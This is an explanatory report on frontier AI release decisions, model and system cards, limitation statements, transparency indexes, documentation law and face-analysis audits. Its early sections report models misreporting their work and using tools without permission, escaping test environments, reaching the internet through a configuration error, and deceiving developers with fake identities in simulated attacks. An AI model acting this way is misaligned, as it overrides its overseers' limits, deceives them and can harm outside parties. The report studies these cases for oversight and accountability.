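OpenAI sets thresholds in advance for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model with a "High" level of such an ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for its commercial success, makes the final decision to accept or reject the recommendations,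 and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and released the model.

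By then the company was already rewriting its rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. The company described its newer process on 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards now have to pass a safety review before each new stage:

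| Stage | What OpenAI checks |
|---|---|
| Research | Whether the model can escape its isolated computers or reach the internet |
| Use by employees | Whether it behaves as intended, and whether monitoring systems can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Further safety tests, alerts from use inside the company, and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

The middle stage adds a formal review of a model's behaviour before anyone outside the company has access to it, a step OpenAI lacked in April 2025. Employees' everyday work also produces evidence from real tasks. However, employees are unlikely to resemble the public, and few will ask the model for help with a delusion.

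### The shelved model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe.

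Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. A weighted average of these measures might well have favoured release. Most users would immediately notice that a model that gives up less easily completes more tasks, but they would have more trouble noticing when it reports work it hasn't done.

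Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the model's release, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. Both are partly right, because OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The decision is good evidence that poor results on behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, even when that could hurt the company. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision, noting that it came just before the company's annual developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The decision also partly answers the sceptic who asked Google to name a single project that its principles had stopped, although it comes from a different company.

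The 2026 decision only partly tests the promise OpenAI made after the sycophancy incident, because this time the model failed measurements. In 2025 the measurements looked good and only a few testers had doubts. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would now hold back a model that passed every test but troubled its testers. Jain's statement also gave no scores or thresholds, so outsiders cannot judge how far short the model fell or whether OpenAI would have released a slightly better one.

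### How much harm the decision avoided

Nobody can count the injuries that an unreleased model would have caused, and its estimated harm should be compared with that of whatever people used instead. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused 12 harmful incidents per million tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale, causes 9. Holding back the new model then avoids 3 incidents per million tasks rather than 12. If a tenth of users switch to a rival's model that causes 15, the number avoided falls to 2.4. If the rival's model is safer than GPT-6 Astra, the number rises above 3. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

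The model that stayed on sale was not especially safe. Jackson cites tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published on the day OpenAI confirmed its decision. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect the simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

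A release decision also comes too late to prevent harm during development. The unreleased model that eWeek described had already reached outside systems. EconoTimes reported in November that California was suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, its agents had escaped from test environments. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra could not have prevented any of those incidents. The reviews before the research and employee stages are more relevant, as is OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI ordered the pause after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

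OpenAI now knows which tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed and has good reason to train its successors to pass them. Those models may pass because they have become more honest and more careful about permission, or because they have learned what the tests look like. By Goodhart's law, a pass after such training is weaker evidence than the original failure was. New tests that the training team has never seen would help show which explanation is right.

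Outside assessors could supply some of these measures. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This should make it harder for OpenAI to overlook a bad result. Jackson goes further and wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because any company has a financial reason to launch and a cautious one may lose customers to a reckless one. This argument is strong where the harm falls on people who never chose the product. But a regulator would still have to choose measures and set thresholds, and would face the same problems with averages, false alarms and tests that become targets.

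OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes relying less on scores alone. It suggests that developers should have to document why a large training run is safe before they continue it. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence, as other safety-critical industries do. Developers would have to explain in it why passing a test is a reason to expect safe behaviour, and reviewers could challenge that explanation. In April 2025, a developer writing a safety case would have had to explain why users' approval was evidence that the model was not flattering them. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

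Anthropic, which released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved its model, acknowledged in the release notes a similar limit to testing, that no set of evaluations reliably catches every way a model can fail. 吕 (2026) reported this in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Anthropic therefore adds outside evaluations and protections that operate while the model is in use.

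## Reporting capabilities and limits in public documents

When a team releases a model, it knows far more about the model's faults than users do. The mushroom team knows how many deadly species its app misses and which region it does worst in, while a forager knows only what is in the app store listing. Developers usually share this knowledge in a model card or, for a whole product, a system card. Either document can be long and still leave out what a particular reader needs.

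### The parts of a model card

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They had in mind a page or two with nine parts, which the mushroom team could fill in like this:

| Part | What the mushroom team would write | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version, date, developer and a contact address | People reporting a fault |
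| Intended use | Suggests species to look up in a field guide; unsuitable for deciding what to eat | Users and buyers |
| Factors | Conditions that may change the results, such as region, light and type of phone | Testers |
| Metrics | Recall on deadly species and the false-alarm rate, with reasons for choosing them | Reviewers |
| Evaluation data | Where the test photographs came from | Researchers repeating the test |
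| Training data | Where the training photographs came from, and which regions supplied few | Developers adapting the model |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each region and type of phone, separately and combined | Buyers comparing products |
| Ethical considerations | An error can kill, and dinner guests never see the warning | Managers and regulators |
| Caveats and recommendations | What the team has not tested, and what to do in those cases | Anyone deciding whether to use the app |

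The quantitative analyses are probably the most valuable part because they should include disaggregated metrics. One sample card in the 2019 paper described a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

The model card format spread widely. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) note in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that the AI platform Hugging Face hosts over two million models, most with some documentation of their strengths, limits and appropriate uses. But a developer can fill in all nine parts of a model card without giving any error rates.

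### From two pages to 30,000 words

A system card also describes the safeguards around a model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, for example, describes a monitor that checks the text and images going into the picture generator, then the finished picture before the user sees it. A business that gets the same model by another route needs to know whether those checks are included.

The large laboratories' cards in 2026 typically have several more parts. Businesses choosing a model look mainly at the capability tests. Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists need the tests of dangerous abilities, and alignment researchers need the tests of whether the model is honest and stays within its instructions. Regulators and journalists can use the outside testers' results and the reasons for release to check whether the company followed its own rules. Ordinary users get little from reading the cards themselves,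 though they may benefit when others read them.

System cards are long. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or just over two hours of reading at 240 words a minute. Anthropic's were the longest on average.

Campsie and colleagues also found the cards hard to compare. Some focus on capability and others on safety, and the number of measured tests they report ranges from a handful to dozens. Even when two laboratories use the same test, they may give their models different tools or different amounts of time to reason. Many models now score close to the maximum on the familiar tests, so small differences in scores mean little. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and Anthropic says this makes it less confident in its own results.

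As an experiment, Free Systems condensed the main findings about AI models onto trading cards. Its *Model Cards* now covers 28 models, and reduces the 28,000 words on GPT-6 Astra to a few scores and a short description. Anyone can read a card in a minute, but it leaves out most of the test conditions. A laboratory could put a similar one-page summary at the start of its long card and link each figure to the test that produced it.

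### How to write a limitation

Many documents contain a sentence such as "The model may be inaccurate in some languages." This is true of every language model, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between two of them, and a Polish speaker can't tell whether Polish is one of the languages.

A usable limitation statement describes under what conditions the model fails, how it fails, how often, how uncertain that rate is, who is affected, and what to do instead. Here is the same warning rewritten for the mushroom app. All the figures are invented.

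> When users ask in Polish whether a mushroom is edible, version 3.2 sometimes describes a poisonous species as safe. It did so for 14 of 200 test questions about poisonous species (7 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 11 per cent). With the same questions in English, it did so twice (1 per cent; interval 0.3 to 4 per cent). Many of the errors involved regional names that foragers use for more than one species. The errors endanger Polish-speaking foragers and anyone who shares their meals. Nobody should eat a mushroom because of an answer in Polish. Users should show the mushroom to a trained identifier or throw it away. Businesses that build on the app should turn off Polish answers about edibility.

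A foraging club could use this information to make a decision. If its members ask about 30 poisonous finds in a season, they should expect about two dangerous answers in Polish and probably none in English.

The advice has to be something the reader can follow. Telling users to ask in English would not help someone who speaks only Polish. A business building on the app can do things that a forager can't, so it needs its own advice.

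Reporting uncertainty matters most when a test is small and the result is perfect. An app that misses 14 per cent of photographs of deadly species would still make no errors on a test of 20 about one time in 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). On a test of 200, an app would have the same chance of a perfect result only if it missed about 1.5 per cent. A confidence interval accounts only for chance in the selection of test cases, so the true error rate could be well outside it if the test photographs are clearer than the ones users take.

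A developer can also make a failure look rarer without writing anything false. If one question in ten concerns a poisonous species, the 7 per cent error rate on those questions can be reported as errors on 0.7 per cent of all questions, which is just as accurate and much less alarming. The developer should therefore state the denominator.

Untested conditions belong in a list separate from known failures. A user who reads "the app misses 30 per cent of deadly species by torchlight" knows not to rely on it in those conditions, but "We have not tested photographs taken by torchlight" leaves the user to guess how well it works. Small developers will have long lists of untested conditions because testing is expensive. For example, testing 200 questions in each of 50 languages would require fluent speakers to check 10,000 answers. A team that can afford to test only three languages can still name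 them.

Real limitation statements often meet part of this standard. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* concerns models that sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform them, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It identifies a weakness and an alternative but doesn't give the size of the performance gap, so a team can't tell whether labelling that many examples would be worthwhile.

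### OpenAI's card for its child-abuse image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Websites can find known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints, but new images have no fingerprint to match, so websites use classifiers to find those. ROOST, which makes free software for online safety teams, calls OpenAI's model card the first published for a CSAM classifier in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

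The card's account of the training data is useful by itself. Some companies train their classifiers on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second method can miss abuse where the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. According to François and colleagues, engineers choosing a tool usually can't find out which method a supplier uses. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting hotline. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases.

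A moderation team will want to know how much work the classifier creates. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, on images users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This restates the first finding, since the same number of abusive images among 52 per cent as many flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right.

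Suppose a website's current tool flags 10,000 images a week, of which 1,000 are abusive. With the same improvement, the new classifier would flag 5,200. At 30 seconds an image, reviewers would save 40 hours a week, but they would still have to look at 1,000 abusive images. A website whose current tool isn't OpenAI's can't assume the same improvement.

The results from early users are harder to apply. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures are not directly comparable, because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a ban also depends on a company's rules. A third company, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That figure measures recall, not how many harmless drawings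 the classifier flagged.

ROOST adds that the card explains why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can differ greatly between a test and real traffic. The difference arises because the content being sought is rare in real traffic, as signs of psychosis are in ChatGPT conversations. A classifier that catches 85 per cent of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000 has a precision of 99.9 per cent in a test with equal numbers of abusive and harmless images, but below 1 per cent on a website where one image in 100,000 is abusive. A team that hired reviewers on the basis of the test figure would have far too few, so it should first run the classifier on a sample of its own uploads.

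The most troubling figures are for race. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3 per cent of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups.

The tags are estimates based on US racial categories, and the test images may not be typical of what people upload. Even so, a gap of at least 23 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance unless the test included only a few dozen images tagged as Black.

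A moderation team can't simply set a lower threshold for images of Black children, because it would need to estimate the race of everyone in every upload, which would introduce more errors and probably cause legal trouble. It could lower the threshold for all images, which would catch more abuse but give reviewers more false alarms. It could also add a second detection tool. If that tool caught half of what OpenAI's classifier missed, detection for images tagged as Black would rise from 61 to about 81 per cent. But Rodriguez and colleagues expect other classifiers to have similar biases, so the two tools might well miss the same images. Other suppliers haven't published comparable figures, so a team can't check a tool for these biases before choosing it.

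OpenAI also reports weaker results for the youngest children and says it has not tested the classifier on video. A team could send images that seem to show very young children to human reviewers even when the classifier's score is low. A video site would have to do its own tests.

Much of the praise for the card comes from people who had campaigned for one. Camille François, ROOST's founding president, and Margaret Mitchell, who helped invent model cards, both signed the article by Rodriguez and colleagues, and ROOST worked with OpenAI on the launch. François and Mitchell still say OpenAI should investigate the cause of the racial gap and show improvement. OpenAI did most of the testing and wrote the card, in which it calls for shared, independent tests.

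Disclosing bad news is better evidence of a company's candour when the company could have kept it secret. Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into another firm's computers during a security test. The disclosure alone is limited evidence of candour, because the other firm could have made the break-in public. It is better evidence if the developer also concludes that the model acted recklessly, when it could have blamed everything on a configuration error. OpenAI could probably have kept the racial gap secret too, since few outsiders could lawfully have tested for it.

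### How complete the documents are

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in 2024, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average fell to 40.

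Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria. That edition also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But even if all three had scored only 15, the other ten companies would have averaged 47.5. Adding companies can't explain why Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, though the new criteria might explain some of that drop.

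Scores also varied widely around the average. The top group of companies scored around 75, the middle group around 35 and the bottom group around 15 (Stanford University, 2025). IBM came first. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did considerably better than the rest, especially on how they build their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that they earned about five times as many points in that area. This may be because a business customer, such as a bank, can demand documents before signing a contract, which a person downloading an app can't do. But only four of the 13 companies were in the business group, so IBM and a few others may account for much of the gap.

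Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, and how people use their models after release. A hospital buying a model doesn't need the computation figure, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a company has hidden its model's faults. Information about use matters more to anyone trying to assess harm.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues looked at whether anyone reports on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who label and moderate data. They scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders, and interviewed developers.

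The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. But only the developer can say with authority where the data came from, what training cost, or who moderated the content. In the interviews, developers said such disclosures often get low priority unless they help sell the product or regulation requires them.

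The comparison probably favours outside researchers. Reuel and colleagues found most of the outside studies by searching for the seven subjects, and kept only peer-reviewed papers. A developer's report that omitted bias therefore lowered the developers' score, while a researcher who never studied bias didn't appear in the data. The decline within the developers' reports is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

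### Why developers withhold details

Rodriguez and colleagues call companies' fear of criticism and lawsuits a major obstacle to reporting. For example, OpenAI's figures in the classifier card allow anyone to write that its tool misses nearly four in ten abusive images tagged as Black. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that hiding a risk doesn't remove it, and that without published results nobody can tell whether one system is better than another. That is a good argument that publishing serves the public, but it doesn't remove the company's legal risk, and a company that publishes alone will be the only one whose faults are known.

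François and colleagues call this problem a "tragedy of first movers", in which each company waits for others to publish comparable figures, so nobody publishes. The researchers want companies to start with whatever tests they have and describe their weaknesses. ROOST has tried gentler pressure through its moderation software, Coop, which displays a model card for every outside tool it includes and leaves fields blank where the supplier has provided nothing.

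Some developers also argue that publishing a list of weaknesses helps people evade a system. François and colleagues respond that most cybersecurity specialists think relying on secrecy alone does more harm than good, because attackers find the weaknesses anyway. They recommend several layers of protection, so that getting past one is not enough. The comparison with cybersecurity is imperfect because a software company can often repair a published flaw within days, while an AI developer may need months to collect data and retrain a classifier. Developers could reasonably publish error rates for each group of children but give exact thresholds and examples of missed images only to approved organisations. OpenAI already restricts the classifier to organisations it has vetted.

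There is no common test for CSAM, and building one is difficult because possessing the necessary images is a crime in most places. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure set of verified images. Developers would submit their models and receive results for each type of image and group of children, without seeing the images. The results would also be comparable, unlike most of those in the laboratories' cards.

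Companies also have commercial reasons for not publishing. Reuel and colleagues think that developers have been slow to adopt detailed documents about their data partly because they fear revealing potentially unlawful uses of it. Where buyers have little choice, a supplier loses few sales by withholding information. For example, François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers that detect new abuse images. A law that makes every company publish at once can overcome some of these obstacles.

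### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require documentation, but for different readers:

| Rule | What the developer must provide | Who gets it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for a high-risk system, including its accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | Organisations that use the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
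| AI Act, Annex IV | A technical file on the same system's design, testing, limits and risk management | Authorities | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation of a general-purpose model, including test results, capabilities and limits, and a summary of its training content | Authorities on request, and businesses that build on the model; the summary is public | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A report on each new frontier model, including its intended uses and, from large developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public | 1 January 2026 |

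The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026, postponed them. The duties now apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

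Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring usable information about limitations, because it requires accuracy figures and the circumstances in which a system may become dangerous, though not confidence intervals. This information appears in instructions for the organisation using the system, so a job applicant rejected by a recruitment system may never see it. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Article 53, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce that article only in August 2026.

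SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The risk assessments it requires concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a company could comply without mentioning that its model flatters users or makes errors in Polish. The company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

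Many products fall outside both laws. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include identifying mushrooms, and the app's developer is unlikely to have trained a frontier model. The list also doesn't seem to cover a social network screening uploads for abuse, so OpenAI probably had no legal duty to publish its classifier's results for Black children.

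## Whether public documents change what developers and buyers do

A public document could reduce harm in three ways. While writing it, the mushroom team may realise that it has never tested the app on photographs taken in the rain, and then do so. After publication, a journalist may write about the app's poor results in one region, and the team may fix them to protect its reputation. A foraging club comparing two apps may also choose the safer one, or use it only in the conditions the document recommends. These ways of reducing harm depend on different people, so a document that no buyer reads could still do some good because an engineer had to fill it in.

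### Finding faults by writing them down

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed methods of documenting AI and 21 empirical studies for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit. They found little evidence directly linking documents to better governance. Only eight of the 37 proposals included any empirical evidence about their design or use. Most inventors of templates had demonstrated them by filling them in themselves, and they are likely to take more care than an engineer with a deadline.

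Some studies found benefits from documentation. In one, documenting a dataset led teams to discuss what they meant by gender and to decide together how to label it. A study of Wikipedia communities found that people made better-informed decisions about a system's design when they treated documentation as a group exercise.

In one experiment, 23 practitioners received a dataset and a task description, and some also received a document about the data. Those with the document were more likely to raise ethical problems unprompted, though the others often recognised problems when the researcher pressed them. Both groups struggled to plan what to do. The participants read a document someone else had prepared, so the experiment reveals little about whether writing one has the same effect.

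The review has stronger evidence on why documents fail, because several workplace studies found similar obstacles. Staff rarely expect a good document to help them get promoted. The people who need it are often on another team, so writers record what is useful to themselves and omit what others need. Some copied text from documents about other systems. If the mushroom team copied its error rates from version 3 into the document for version 4, a buyer would have no way of knowing. Some writers also left questions blank rather than look for the answer, and those who put off the work until the end had often forgotten the details.

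Some developers misunderstood how bias could arise in their work and wrote that it wasn't relevant. Others had concerns but hesitated to record them because they felt unqualified to predict how other people would use the system, feared lawsuits or bad publicity, or worried that readers would assume the listed risks had been dealt with.

A developer who finds and records a fault may lack the authority to fix it. At one organisation, staff who labelled data recognised that identity is complex, but business demands largely determined the labels, and the organisation kept sorting people into separate racial categories. User research has the same weakness when the researcher who finds a danger can't delay the launch.

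Many practitioners want software to fill in as much of a document as possible. It could insert the latest test results, which would solve the problem of copied error rates. But it can't easily supply the reasons for a design decision, which reviewers often need to judge possible harms. In a later version of their review, which includes 22 empirical studies, Winecoff and Bogen warn that the parts most important for managing risk could therefore become the most out of date.

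Connecting the document to a decision is more promising. Suppose the mushroom team's form requires the number of test photographs for each deadly species, and any number below 50 automatically schedules a review. Somebody would then notice if the team ignored the gap. This works only for risks that the form's designer foresaw, and it will sometimes trigger unnecessary reviews.

Winecoff and Bogen chose publications they considered relevant rather than following a fixed search rule, and they accept that other researchers might have interpreted those publications differently. The empirical studies examined practitioners and published documents, so they can show whether a developer noticed a problem but not whether fewer people were harmed.

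### Naming companies in public

The best-known case of publication apparently changing AI products concerns software that classifies faces as male or female. In May 2017, the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). It used photographs of parliamentarians, with fairly even numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of them. Microsoft's and IBM's made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men.

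The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017, without naming any company in it, and published the names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
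|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall accuracy did not fall for any of the companies.

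There are good reasons to think the audit contributed. Microsoft and IBM referred to it when they announced their new versions. The companies the audit had not named also seemed to be about a year behind, since their overall error rates in 2018 were similar to those of the named companies in 2017.

But nobody knows how well Amazon's and Kairos's products did in 2017. If Amazon's product misclassified 50 per cent of darker-skinned women that year, the drop in its error rate to 31 per cent would be about as large as Microsoft's and IBM's improvements of 19 and 18 points. In that case, the whole industry was improving and the audit might have made no difference. If Amazon's error rate was 31 per cent in both years, the evidence that the audit made a difference would be much stronger.

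The companies also differed in other ways. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police. They chose Kairos because it had already engaged publicly with the audit, so it was under some of the same pressure as the named companies. With only three named companies and two unnamed ones, a single company's plans could account for much of the difference.

The companies might also have improved more on this particular test than in general. They didn't have the photographs, but the published paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. IBM tested its new version on a replica and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99 per cent confidence. Studies of eye screening can similarly make a system look better by leaving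 out the images it rejects.

### After the face analysis audit

Better gender classification doesn't necessarily make other uses of facial analysis safer. In 2019, NIST published tests of 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches, which can lead police to the wrong person, were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

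Fixing a problem can also cause new harm. After the audit, IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing website. The people pictured had no chance to consent to this use of their faces.

In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until the United States had a federal law on the technology. These decisions could have prevented more wrongful arrests than any improvement to a gender classifier. Campaigners had cited the audit in their letters to companies. But the companies acted just after mass protests over racial injustice, which could easily have been the more important cause.

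The audit was probably also more effective than a model card because outsiders chose the test, applied it to several competitors and published the results together. A company that did nothing would therefore look worse than its rivals. A developer writing its own model card chooses what to measure and can leave out comparisons with competitors.

Public comparisons of companies may not have a lasting effect, though. The average score on Stanford's transparency index rose after the first edition but later fell back, and changes to the index may explain part of the fall. OpenAI disclosed a large gap for images tagged as Black in the card for its child-abuse image classifier. If it repeats the same test on the next version, outsiders could check whether the gap has narrowed, which would help show whether the company had responded to its own disclosure.

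There is more evidence from other industries, and *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of it. Prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to cleaner restaurants. Public report cards for healthcare providers also changed behaviour, but some providers responded by being more selective about which patients they treated. An AI developer could do something similar by declaring its hardest cases outside the product's intended use. For example, the mushroom team could improve its published recall by excluding photographs taken at dusk, even if foragers kept taking them.

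Restaurant grades have two advantages over most AI documents. An inspector assigns the grade, and customers see it when deciding where to eat.

### An experiment with good and bad systems

In theory, pressure from buyers can lead companies to publish error rates even when no law requires it. Suppose three mushroom-identification apps miss 2, 10 and 30 per cent of deadly species, and buyers know only the average, 14 per cent. The developer of the best app gains by publishing its figure. Buyers then expect the other two apps to miss 20 per cent on average, so the developer of the middle one gains by publishing too. Buyers can then work out the last app's figure even if its developer doesn't publish it.

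Disclosure works only if buyers can trust the published figures and treat missing ones as a bad sign. Erlei and colleagues note that, in practice, sellers publish selectively, delay bad news or hide it in complicated documents. The researchers therefore ran an experiment to see how people choose when given all, some or none of the relevant information.

The researchers recruited 330 people online, each of whom made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 15 per cent. After every decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct and were shown a new set of ten systems.

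The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and whether participants saw a label with each system's test accuracy or no information about the systems. This gave six combinations, with 50 people in each. Every good system had a high accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones, because a system can do well on a test and badly elsewhere. A high label therefore made a system more likely to be good but did not guarantee it, and only bad systems had low labels.

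With six bad systems, for example, four good systems and two bad ones had high labels. Someone who picked any of those six would get a good system two-thirds of the time, compared with 40 per cent for someone who picked from all ten at random. The chance of a correct answer would rise from 45 to 65 per cent:

(2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 15%) = 65%

The middle columns of this table show the same calculation for each market. The last column shows the improvement that Erlei and colleagues measured, converted from the coins that participants earned into correct answers.

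| Bad systems out of ten | Expected accuracy, random choice | Expected accuracy, choice by label | Measured gain from labels per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 1.2 more correct answers |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 0.8 more |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 0.3 more, which could be chance |

Labels didn't significantly change how often people delegated. The gain came from people choosing better systems when they delegated. This is encouraging for short documents, since a single imperfect figure helped people avoid many of the bad systems.

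The labels failed when nine systems were bad because even a careful choice was usually wrong. From earlier studies, the researchers expected people to get about 55 per cent of these decisions right without help. A person with that accuracy should never delegate to a system with a 34 per cent chance of being right, yet participants in this market delegated about a third of their decisions. Participants without labels learned little from experience. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

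### Why full information was not enough

Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one. They had full information, including a second figure for the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people with no information, but delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions.

Participants lost an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30, by not delegating every decision. Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time alone would get about 75 per cent right by delegating the share of decisions that participants did, and 90 per cent by delegating all of them.

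Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate their own judgement, prefer to stay in control, or distrust AI even when they have good information about it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Across all conditions, people who were more familiar with a task delegated less, which fits with them trusting their own judgement. People's general willingness to take risks did not explain how often they delegated.

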